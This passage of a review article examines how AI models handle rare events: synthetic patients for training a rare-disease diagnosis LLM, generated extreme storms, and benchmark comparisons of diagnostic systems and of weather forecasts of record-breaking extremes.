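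Chen and colleagues built RaDaR by further training a compact existing LLM on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. For each case, a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out the reasoning that led to the diagnosis, and RaDaR learned to imitate it. The researchers then had RaDaR attempt selected cases several times and trained it to prefer the reasoning that ended in the right diagnosis.

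The synthetic cases come from the Orphanet database, which for many diseases lists the features that patients have and roughly how often each occurs. A program turns such a list into a patient in several steps:

1. It picks up to three of the disease's common features as the core of the case.
2. It goes through the remaining features and includes each with a probability based on how often it occurs.
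3. It makes the picture less tidy. It replaces a few features with vaguer terms (toe walking might become "gait disturbance"), swaps in a few features of similar diseases, and sometimes drops up to half of a long list, as a hurried doctor might.
4. It chooses an age that fits the disease.
5. An LLM, GPT-4o, writes the features up as a case history without being told the disease, which makes a textbook description less likely. It then receives the name and corrects anything implausible.

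Chen and colleagues created 30 synthetic patients per disease. To find out what these cases contributed, they trained several versions of a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on real cases only, synthetic cases only, or both.

Before training, they had set aside up to three real cases of each disease for testing, so diseases with three or fewer cases had none left to train on. For these diseases, adding the synthetic patients raised accuracy by 7.31 percentage points. The gain was smaller for diseases with more real cases. This suggests that the synthetic patients helped mainly by filling gaps in the training data, since extra practice in diagnosis would probably have helped with the other diseases as well.

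But the evidence on cause is weaker than in the cyclone experiment. The synthetic cases in RaDaR's full training set cover more diseases but also triple the number of cases, and the study had no control like Sun and colleagues' random deletions. A suitable control would add the same number of synthetic cases, but with diseases that the real cases already covered well.

The models also differed in their prior training. Each FourCastNet model began with random values and learned about weather only from the data the team gave it. The LLM had already been trained on a large amount of public text, which may have included descriptions of the diseases or even some of the test cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The 7.31 points may therefore measure how much practice cases help a model already trained on text about the diseases, and the effect of having no information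 about a disease in training could be larger.

The version trained only on synthetic patients reached an accuracy of 39.08%, compared with 37.58% for the version trained only on real ones. Lists of symptoms and their frequencies could therefore replace tens of thousands of case reports without any loss of accuracy. However, RaDaR's training set has about twice as many synthetic cases as real ones, so the result doesn't mean that each synthetic case is as useful for training as a real one. The result may mostly reflect how unevenly the real cases are spread across diseases, since a model can't learn much about the lesser-known diseases from thousands of reports about the better-known ones.

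Accuracy rose steadily as the number of synthetic patients per disease increased from 1 to 30. On the main test set, it was proportional to the number of patients raised to the power 0.082, so each doubling multiplied accuracy by about 1.06, for example from 37% to 39%. If the trend continued, getting from 39% to 50% would take about 600 synthetic patients per disease, 20 times the most that Chen and colleagues tried. The trend might well flatten before then, because every synthetic patient with a given disease comes from the same list of features.

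That list is also the method's basic limit, because synthetic cases can contain only what somebody has already recorded. If Orphanet has left out an important symptom, the synthetic patients will lack it too, and if an entry is wrong, the program may repeat the mistake in many of them. The program can't create patients for a disease if Orphanet has no list of its features. RaDaR's training data cover 5,877 diseases, and nearly 2,000 more have no cases, real or synthetic.

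Training data has the largest gaps for the rarest diseases. Real cases covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Adding synthetic cases raised this to 32.84%, which still left about two thirds of these diseases without a training case. Accuracy in this group rose by 7.32 points, the largest gain of any prevalence group.

The model trained on synthetic patients also improved somewhat on diseases for which the program couldn't make any, though it was less accurate on these than on the others. This resembles the cyclone models' success with storms in an ocean where they had seen no strong ones. Chen and colleagues don't show what carried over, but it may have been knowledge of related diseases or simply practice in working through a difficult case.

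Both experiments show that including rare cases in training matters, but the size of the effect differs greatly. FourCastNet could not forecast strong cyclones at all without them in its training data, whereas the LLM could draw on other knowledge and lost a few points. The experiments also suggest two partial remedies, adding similar cases from elsewhere and adding cases built from recorded knowledge. Weather researchers have an advantage with the second because physical equations can produce a storm stronger than any on record, while medicine has no equations that can produce a disease nobody has described.

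### Training on storms that have not happened

The simplest way to improve a model's handling of rare events is to make them count for more during training. In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026), changing how the training data were sampled and weighted helped a fast AI imitation of a detailed physics simulation match the simulation's extremes. In *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, models trained specifically to predict extreme events were clearly better at predicting storm strength. But as Sun and colleagues point out, extra weight can't help with a kind of storm that the training data don't contain.

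Correcting a model's output can also be effective. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-TC* that AI weather models tend to greatly underestimate the strength of cyclones. Their simple correction made one such model competitive with the best operational forecasts of wind speed and pressure. This is a large practical gain, but the result doesn't show whether the correction would work for a storm stronger than any it was fitted to.

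Filling the gap in the training data requires generating the missing storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They used a weather model that combines physical equations with learned components to search for small changes in the starting conditions that would turn Fiona into a storm like Sandy, which struck the East Coast of the United States in 2012. The search runs a forecast, calculates how each starting value affects the pressure at the target location, adjusts the values slightly, and repeats this 1,000 times. The resulting storm turned toward the coast and reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for the real Sandy.

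Hakim and Agrawal suggest using these invented storms as training data, but they haven't trained a model on them. The weather model was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and the method doesn't show how likely a storm is. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar size instead, none produced anything close to the invented storm. A model trained on many storms of this kind might therefore predict them too often.

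Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, developed a method that does keep track of probability. Three of them also worked on the cyclone experiment. They run 400 physics simulations of a summer side by side. At intervals, an AI model forecasts which simulations are heading for a heat wave, and the program copies those and drops others. The program records every copy and deletion, so it can calculate how often such a heat wave would occur without them. The estimates were accurate for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while an ordinary set of 400 simulations was accurate only up to about once in 50 years.

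The AI model was much less reliable when used alone. It had trained on 100 simulated years, and its own simulations gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. It was useful as a guide because it only had to rank simulations from the physics-based model, which produced the actual heat waves. Lancelin and colleagues propose training future AI models on the resulting collections of extremes, but have not yet done so.

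A model trained on simulated extremes may learn the simulator's mistakes. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026) compared AI climate models with the data they had learned from. Those trained on a physics-based simulation copied its errors, including too many hot days. RaDaR's synthetic patients have the same weakness, because they can be no better than the Orphanet entries behind them.

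*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging removal experiment since the one on FourCastNet. The researchers built StormGen, an AI system that takes the first hours of a storm over southeast Texas and generates many ways it might continue. They withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm from its training, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. StormGen still generated storms more extreme than any in its training data. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall, and the results did not get steadily worse for more severe storms.

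But StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. Its users specify the kind of storm to generate, and in this test Tsao and colleagues specified an extreme one. StormGen didn't have to predict from the early hours that the storm would become extreme, which is what FourCastNet got wrong. It also tends to make storms too long and too wet. For two watersheds in Houston, its median estimate of Harvey's rainfall over 24 hours was 268 millimeters, compared with 168 in the reference data. StormGen is useful for testing whether a drainage system could cope with an extreme storm, but officials deciding whether to order an evacuation need a forecast.

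Another approach is to use physics to extrapolate beyond the training data. In *FAST-ML* (2026), an AI component estimates how favorable the surrounding winds, temperature and humidity are, and a physics-based hurricane model calculates how the storm grows. The combination performed well on Pacific storms excluded from its training. Like the FourCastNet result, this shows success in a different ocean, but not that the system can forecast storms stronger than those it learned from.

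Newer AI weather models may forecast cyclones better than FourCastNet even without special training. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones and found that they located most storms more accurately than a leading physics-based system. The two models in operational use still underestimated peak winds. Both were trained first on ERA5, which also understates cyclone winds, and then on data with stronger winds, but the storms they forecast remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. This is consistent with the early training data having a lasting effect, though Chalumeau and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove the cause.

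None of these projects closes the gap that Sun and colleagues found, because none of the researchers trained a weather model on artificial extremes and then showed that it could forecast real storms stronger than any real storm in its training data. As of October 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) still listed two experiments as future work. One would retrain the newer models with extreme events removed, and the other would use large sets of simulated rare events to test whether the models can forecast what has never been observed.

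## Tests on solved rare-disease cases

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how much extra training cases helped one model. Most of the evidence on how well finished systems diagnose rare diseases comes instead from patients whose doctors have already diagnosed them. Researchers remove the diagnosis from the patient's record and give the rest to a system, which returns a ranked list of diseases. They usually score the lists by top-1 or top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct disease is ranked first or in the top five.

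Marking these lists takes some care, because one disease can have several names. An LLM might answer "Riley-Day syndrome" when the record has the same condition as "hereditary sensory and autonomic neuropathy, type III". In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which two graders agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 difficult cases. Their own software instead matches each answer to an entry in a disease dictionary. Other teams have an LLM do the marking. Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks for DeepRare with those of specialists in 240 cases. The marks agreed in 88% of cases, and the specialists were more generous in another 10%.

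### One benchmark, two winners

Reese and colleagues took 5,213 cases of 378 genetic diseases from the Phenopacket Store, a public collection in which curators have coded published case reports as HPO terms. Exomiser received these terms, an average of 16 per case. The seven LLMs received a short text that a program had written from them, giving the patient's sex, age and the features that doctors had found or ruled out. None of the systems received genetic data. Exomiser ranked the correct diagnosis first much more often than the best LLM, OpenAI's o1-preview. These top-1 scores are the same in the preprint and the journal version (*European Journal of Human Genetics*, 2026).

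| System | Right disease first | In the top 3 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best LLM) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical LLM) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Several of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed both Exomiser and the disease dictionary they used for marking.

Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark and reported the opposite order. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 48.17%, higher than that of every other LLM and phenotype tool they tried, including Exomiser. Reese and colleagues don't give a top-5 figure, but Exomiser's must lie between its top-3 and top-10 accuracy, 46.3% and 58.5%. A smooth curve through Exomiser's scores would put its top-5 accuracy at 50 or 51%, slightly ahead of RaDaR. Both papers can be right only if Exomiser's accuracy rose by less than two percentage points from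 top-3 to top-5, or if the two teams ran Exomiser or scored its answers differently.

The choice of top-5 accuracy probably didn't cause the disagreement. In Reese and colleagues' test, Exomiser's lead over o1-preview grows from 12 points when only the first-ranked diagnosis counts to 22 when any of the top ten counts, so longer lists should help Exomiser. On another benchmark, RareBench, the winner did depend on the measure. LIRICAL, an older tool that calculates how much each symptom raises or lowers the odds of each disease, had the best top-1 accuracy, but RaDaR and another LLM beat it on top-5 accuracy.

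The scoring rules may have mattered more. Exomiser returns exact genetic subtypes, which symptoms alone often can't tell apart, and Reese and colleagues treated closely related subtypes as the same disease. Chen and colleagues used a stricter rule on RaDaR's main test. A broader name counted as correct only if it covered fewer than ten disorders, and an answer more specific than the recorded diagnosis counted as wrong. A similar rule on the shared benchmark would have lowered Exomiser's score more than the LLMs' scores. The two teams also may not have used exactly the same cases, since one of Chen and colleagues' tables lists 5,627.

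The difference between the LLMs is clearer. The top-5 accuracy of o1-preview can't have been higher than its top-10 accuracy of 36.8%, so RaDaR did at least 11 points better. Reese and colleagues tested LLMs dating from late 2023 to early 2025, none of which had RaDaR's training on rare-disease cases. Some of RaDaR's gain could come from test cases appearing in its training data, because it was trained on public case reports and the benchmark consists of such reports. On the available evidence, a specialized LLM performs roughly as well as Exomiser when both work from symptoms alone.

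Exomiser does better when it has the patients' genetic data. Reese and colleagues found that it then ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 diagnosed cases from a large British sequencing project. LLMs also do better when they can consult a database. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of LLMs. One system that looked up diseases in Orphanet and a genetic database ranked the correct diagnosis first in 41.4% of cases from the Phenopacket Store, where LLMs without such help mostly scored 19 to 24%. This is higher than Exomiser's 35.5% without genetic data, but the two tests used different versions of the collection.

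Language makes little difference to these scores. According to *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025), GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of 4,917 cases described in English, and in 16.9 to 20.6% of the same cases in nine other languages.

The low scores are more likely due to gaps in knowledge. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (2025) tested six LLMs on the main features and causal genes of 10,892 diseases in Orphanet. They generally recalled little of what curators had recorded. GPT-4 and Claude did best, producing over 60% of the known gene links, but they were worse at naming exact symptoms. Their answers were often close, though, and approximate knowledge can be enough if another program ranks the diseases. When the researchers gave LIRICAL the LLMs' lists of symptoms instead of the curated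 ones, it ranked diseases for 8,000 patients almost as well.

### What an agent gains by looking things up

DeepRare, Zhao and colleagues' agent system, gives an LLM more than 40 tools and a bank of past cases for filling such gaps. The system searches and checks repeatedly, storing the results in a shared memory.

This support matters more than the choice of LLM. On average across five public test sets, GPT-4o alone ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of cases, compared with 54.7% when it ran DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3 improved from 26.2% to 56.9%.

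Zhao and colleagues also give scores for each test set in their 2025 preprint. The table compares DeepRare with Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone in reasoning mode, the second-best system on average. For two of the smaller sets, the preprint gives two slightly different DeepRare scores, and the table shows the lower one.

| Test set and source | Cases | Diseases | Claude, top 1 | DeepRare, top 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
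| MME, from research papers | 40 | 17 | 28% | 70% |
| LIRICAL, from research papers | 370 | 252 | 38% | 56% |
| DDD, from research papers | 2,283 | 2,150 | 34% | 48% |
| RAMEDIS, uploaded by scientists | 624 | 74 | 42% | 73% |
| MyGene2, uploaded case reports | 146 | 58 | 34% | 74% |
| HMS, a German outpatient clinic | 88 | 39 | 44% | 57% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare, a Boston hospital | 1,875 | 355 | 14% | 29% |
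| Xinhua, a Shanghai hospital | 975 | 314 | Not tested | 58% |

The paper's headline figure for DeepRare, an average top-1 accuracy of 57.18%, appears to give each of the seven public test sets equal weight, so the 40 cases from MME count as much as the 1,875 from Boston. If every case counts equally, the scores in the table give about 46%. RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that DeepRare put the right disease first in more than 57% of cases, which seems to misread the average.

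DeepRare's advantage also depends on the measure. On DDD, the largest set, the older phenotype tool PhenoBrain had a top-1 accuracy of 39%, nine percentage points below DeepRare's, but both had a top-5 accuracy of 63%.

An agent that searches the web could find the published report of a test patient, which would inflate its scores on the literature sets. The Xinhua patients are a useful check because their records aren't public, and DeepRare still ranked the right disease first for 58% of them.

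Ten physicians reviewed the references DeepRare gave for its diagnoses in 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the references reliable and relevant. Some of the others were made-up links.

### From tidy reports to hospital notes

Every system struggled with the Boston hospital's records. DeepRare did best, ranking the right disease first in 29% of them, while PhenoBrain did so in only 8%. Published case reports are much easier to interpret because the writer already knows the diagnosis when choosing which details to include. Hospital notes also include the patient's other health problems.

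But hospital patients aren't always harder to diagnose than published ones. Claude did better on the German clinic's patients than on any of the literature sets, and DeepRare scored higher on the Shanghai patients than on DDD. The Shanghai patients averaged only four HPO terms each, while the Boston patients averaged about ten. Genetic tests had confirmed all the Shanghai diagnoses, whereas the Boston cases came from filtering a general hospital's records for rare diseases, so some of those patients may have been in the hospital for an unrelated problem.

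In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a smaller test from the same Boston records. They used an LLM to search the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases and found mentions in 223. Four medical students then checked each mention, and the researchers kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. Another search of the discharge summaries extracted about 128 symptoms and findings per patient, roughly ten times as many as in the usual benchmarks.

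The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, included the right disease in its top ten for 35.2% of the patients. Some patients had more than one rare disease, and when the researchers counted diseases instead of patients, the figure was 40.1%. The model ranked the right disease first about 20% of the time on either count. When the models failed, relevant symptoms were usually present, but the models ranked other diseases higher. The models did better when more of the patient's features matched the standard description of the disease.

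These scores are from older, fairly small models, so they are weak evidence of how well the best current ones perform. The task is also somewhat artificial, because the models received only a list of the 128 findings. A doctor reading a discharge summary would know which findings were new, which were side effects of treatment and which had brought the patient to the hospital.

RaDaR, which reads the notes themselves, did much better on hospital records. Chen and colleagues tested it on 334 patients from four hospitals in China and Singapore, cutting off each record just before the first mention of the diagnosis. Its top-5 accuracy ranged from 48.1% in Singapore to 84.1% at Xijing Hospital in China. Only 27 patients came from Xijing, so the 95% confidence interval there runs from about two thirds to over 90%. RaDaR scored 66.9% at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which supplied 211 of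 the patients. The notes may still have contained strong hints, such as results of tests that doctors ordered because they already suspected the disease.

### Missing information

In their main test, Chen and colleagues gave RaDaR published case reports in two forms. The first stops before any diagnostic tests, such as genome sequencing or a search for an infection, and the second continues to just before the final diagnosis. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 42.5% on the first and 70.3% on the second. The two forms don't cover exactly the same cases, but a 28-point difference is far too large to come from rarity alone. Much of the apparent failure on rare diseases comes from trying to diagnose patients who haven't yet had the right test.

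A newer system shows the same pattern in patients followed from one visit to the next. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from RaDaR's, tested several LLMs on 8,567 cases. For the first visit, the models had the patient's history and, generally, what a doctor could learn without laboratory tests or scans. For the follow-up visit, they also had the results of those tests and scans.

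| System | Right disease first, first visit | Right disease first, after tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 81.0% |
| RareLens | 65.5% | 88.4% |

RareLens combines the answers of many LLMs and has learned how much weight to give each model's reasoning. Together, the models suggested an average of 26.7 different diseases per patient at the first visit. Even in the hardest cases, where at least ten of the individual models had failed to rank the right disease first, RareLens ranked it first 15.3% of the time.

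Genetic data can make as large a difference as other tests. For 109 of the Shanghai patients, DeepRare's top-1 accuracy rose from 46.8% with symptoms alone to 70.6% when their genetic data was added. In Zhao and colleagues' published paper, which covers 168 such patients, DeepRare reached 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so this comparison shows what an LLM and further searches add to Exomiser's results.

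In a harder test, the system runs the investigation itself. *DxDirector* evaluated this "full-process" setting on 22,901 rare-disease cases. The paper's specialized model, also called DxDirector, was 36.2% accurate, compared with 33.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 24.1% for GPT-4o. These scores are much lower than those of RaDaR and RareLens after tests, though the studies measured accuracy differently.

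LLMs also seem to struggle with early uncertainty in cases of common diseases. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic* describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, who took 21 LLMs through 29 textbook cases step by step. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the questions about which diseases to consider at the start. They tended to settle on one answer too early. Models had to choose every correct option from a list, and any mistake counted as a failure, so an 80% failure rate doesn't mean that they missed the right disease 80% of the time. In the RareLens study, GPT-5's top five diagnoses at the first visit included the right disease in 72.3% of cases.

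GPT-5 is the most recent general model with a large published test on diagnosing rare diseases, and newer models have since replaced it. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Xu and colleagues tested somewhat later models on the easier task of choosing which of 30 medical specialties a patient should see first. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a suitable specialty in 71.4% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 69.5%. On 78 published cases, the 14 LLMs averaged 59.8%, compared with 49.1% for nurses and 45.7% for people with no medical training.

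### What coding leaves out

Information can also be lost after a doctor writes it down. When Chen and colleagues replaced the hospitals' full notes with automatically extracted phenotype codes, RaDaR's top-5 accuracy fell sharply.

| Hospital | Patients | Full notes | Phenotype codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% |

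The patients and their diseases were the same in both columns, so rarity can't explain the difference. RaDaR's training may partly explain it, since the model was trained mostly on written cases and saw few bare lists of codes. But DeepRare, which was designed to handle codes, did about as badly at Peking Union, 34.7 points below RaDaR's score with the full notes. That result may understate what DeepRare can do, because Chen and colleagues' reproduction of it lacked one tool, which was offline, and part of its bank of past cases.

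Nguyen and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they combined results from many studies. Systems given codes averaged 39.6% top-1 accuracy, compared with 47.3% for systems given text, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Coding quality may explain why the two findings differ. In the public benchmarks, experts usually chose the codes carefully, while Chen and colleagues used a program to extract them from ordinary notes. A hospital that wants to use a phenotype tool should therefore test its coding as well as the tool.

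### Does accuracy fall as diseases get rarer?

Few papers break down accuracy by how rare the diseases are, so Nguyen and colleagues compared whole benchmarks. They used Orphanet's data to estimate the share of diseases in each benchmark that affect fewer than one person in a million.

| Benchmark | Diseases below 1 in a million | Cases per disease | Top-1 accuracy of LLMs working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
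| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6 to 46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2 to 19.7% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2 to 8.5 | 15.4 to 23.6% |

On average, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for every ten-point increase in the share of these very rare diseases. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so rarity may not be the cause. RareBench and MAC Medline have almost the same share of very rare diseases, but LLMs usually did worse on MAC Medline, which has a different disease in nearly every case. The researchers could find prevalence data for only about half of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store.

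Comparing groups within one benchmark avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues divided their cases by prevalence and found that RaDaR led the next-best model by 1.07 points for diseases affecting 1 to 5 people in 10,000, but by 6.90 points for the rarest group. RaDaR's extra training helped most where other models were weakest. Even with that lead, RaDaR could still miss most of the rarest diseases.

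In Nguyen and colleagues' review, the sharpest contrast is between diseases that were in a model's training data and diseases that weren't. MINT, an LLM trained on rare-disease cases, ranked the right disease first in 47.6% of new cases when its training had included that disease, but in only 7.0% when it hadn't. A similar model that could search for information ranked the right disease first in 13.8% of cases involving unfamiliar diseases. Those diseases may also have been harder to recognize, but a drop this large suggests that the gains from specialized training can be mostly limited to the diseases it covers. MINT has only 3 billion parameters, and larger models have more general knowledge to draw on.

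### The same cases in front of doctors

DeepRare has also outscored specialists. According to RARE Daily, five physicians with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases worked from the same coded symptoms as DeepRare. They could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of cases, and the physicians' first answer was right in 54.6%. The correct diagnosis was among DeepRare's top five answers in 78.5% of cases and among the physicians' top five in 65.6%.

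DeepRare and the doctors worked from identical inputs, but these suit DeepRare better because doctors don't normally diagnose from a list of codes. They examine the patient, ask questions and order tests. If doctors lose as much information from coding as RaDaR did, the comparison underestimates them. On the other hand, these were experienced specialists with internet access, and most patients with a rare disease first see someone who knows far less about it. In Chen and colleagues' trial of doctors using RaDaR, physicians with a median of four years' experience diagnosed about 12% of their cases correctly before getting any help.

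Measures based on long lists also favor AI systems. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* compared PhenoBrain with 50 physicians.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhenoBrain | 49.3% | 61.3% | 81.3% |
| Physicians alone | 40.7% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Physicians with outside help | 44.7% | 51.1% | 52.4% |

The doctors' scores barely improve after the third answer, probably because few doctors listed ten diseases. PhenoBrain leads by 33 points for the top ten answers but only 9 for the first answer, where the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The results also vary by specialty. PhenoBrain's first answer was right in 53.3% of nephrology cases, compared with 11.7% for the unaided doctors, but in cardiology the doctors scored 53.3% and PhenoBrain 20%.

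Ao and co-authors (2025) reportedly found a much wider gap, with the best LLM scoring 78.9% and physicians 26.3% on 152 cases. Nguyen and colleagues list what appears to be the same study with a top-1 accuracy of 64.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 78.9% may include cases where the correct diagnosis was further down the model's list. If so, a fair comparison would give the physicians the same number of guesses. The cases came from the Chinese Rare Disease List, where fewer than 2% of the diseases affect under one person in a million, so the gap is evidence about relatively well-known rare diseases. RareLens also outperformed unaided physicians in a comparison with 23 doctors and 1,287 cases.

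Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR could identify the right disease earlier than doctors did. They used the records of 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals and gave RaDaR what the doctors had known at each visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the right disease at least one visit before the doctors first recorded suspecting it, and in another 26% it did so at the same visit. One patient had lived for 16 years with an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body, and genetic tests of the blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested the correct disorder, PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, at the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth, and a genetic test of the affected tissue later supported the diagnosis.

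On average, RaDaR was 1.87 months ahead of the doctors, though this probably overstates the time it would have saved. RaDaR could name up to ten diseases at every visit, and it got credit as soon as one was right. The doctors got credit only once they wrote the disease down or ordered a specific test for it, and they may have thought of it earlier. The comparison also doesn't count the effort of investigating RaDaR's wrong suggestions.

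### Limits of testing on solved cases

A system may have been trained on the cases used to test it. Nguyen and colleagues judged this a serious risk in 18 of the 19 results they combined. Testing on private hospital records reduces the risk, but outsiders can't use those records to check the results. The review found no test that an independent group had repeated, and each of the three main systems here performed best in a comparison run by its own developers or their colleagues. Exomiser could have a similar advantage, because the disease descriptions it uses come from the medical literature, possibly including some of the reports used as test cases.

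Solved cases also leave out undiagnosed patients, who may need help most. These patients may have unusual symptoms, a disease nobody has described, or a genetic change that standard tests miss. A system could do well on solved cases because it recognizes the same patterns doctors do, then fail on patients those doctors couldn't diagnose.

Most of these benchmarks also leave out patients without a rare disease, so a system never has to decide that the patient has something common. RareLens's screening test included both groups. RareLens flagged 77.8% of the patients with a rare disease and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others, and 82% of its flags were right. But about 27% of the patients in its data had a rare disease. If the share were 5%, which is closer to the general population's, only about 39% of its flags would be right.

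Finally, even a large benchmark may contain very few patients with any one disease. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare was 100% accurate for 1,013 of the 2,919 diseases they tested. But their 6,401 cases average only about two per disease, and the DDD set averages barely more than one. If every patient had a different disease, a system that diagnosed half of them correctly would be 100% accurate for half of the diseases and 0% for the rest.

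## Tests on past disasters and record-breaking weather

Researchers can test a trained model by running it on past events from outside its training data and comparing its output with what happened. This takes much less computation than retraining the model without extreme events, and a single test can cover several models and thousands of events. Weather researchers can also run physics-based models on the same events to see whether the events were hard for any method to predict.

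### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from Fudan University.

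The team divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells, each a quarter of a degree across. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, the years used to train most of the AI models. Anything beyond those limits in a test year counted as a record. A heat record could therefore occur in cold weather, and the data include the unusually mild start of 2020 in Siberia.

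By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The team checked every cell twice a day, so one heat wave can produce thousands of records. Heat records still made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked, so they hardly affect a model's average score.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank after five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

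The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their temperature forecasts were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, as if limited to values near the most extreme in their training data. They also predicted too few records. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, but its errors grew much less with the margin. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones had a similar limit to the AI models here.

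The three AI models also tended to miss the same records, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. A forecaster who took their agreement as a sign of certainty could be badly misled. A physics-based forecast would be a more useful second opinion.

The test favored the AI models in some ways, which makes HRES's better performance on records more convincing. The AI models' starting conditions came from ERA5, which uses observations from up to nine hours after the forecast begins, compared with three hours for HRES. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included some temperatures beyond the 2017 limits. Another version was trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, and HRES still outperformed it on records.

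### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on days when something extreme happened can reward a bad forecaster. Suppose that on each of 100 summer days, the high has a 90% chance of being 36 degrees and a 10% chance of being 41. An honest forecaster predicts the average, 36.5 degrees, every day, while another always predicts 41. If only the 41-degree days are scored, the second forecaster looks perfect, even though its forecast was 5 degrees too high on about 90 of the 100 days.

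| Days used for scoring | Typical error, honest forecaster | Typical error, forecaster who always says 41 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 days | 1.5 degrees | 4.7 degrees |
| Only the 10 days that reached 41 | 4.5 degrees | 0 degrees |

(The typical error here is the root mean square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used.)

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) named the problem and warned that scoring forecasts only when extreme events occur rewards always predicting calamity. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even well-calibrated forecasts will look too low if people examine them only after such events.

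Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in three ways. They reported errors for all weather as well as for records, and HRES showed no sign of exaggerating in general. They also counted false alarms and found that, for any given share of records caught, a larger share of HRES's record warnings were correct. Finally, they compared only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not a record followed. This left far fewer cases, but HRES was still more accurate.

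Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was still between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so when the future is uncertain they forecast something close to the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES computes a single possible outcome, which may well be extreme.

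Averaging helps explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but it can't by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. On the ten hottest days in the example, the average forecast is 4.5 degrees too low. A forecast drawn at random from the same possibilities would do slightly worse. It would be exactly right a tenth of the time and five degrees too low otherwise, for a root-mean-square error of 4.7 degrees. So HRES must either have had better information about the record days or have run too hot in general. It did predict slightly too many heat records at short lead times. But when Zhang and colleagues compared hits with false alarms, they also tried shifting every model's forecasts up and down, which should undo much of the effect of averaging. HRES still did better.

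### Newer models on record heat

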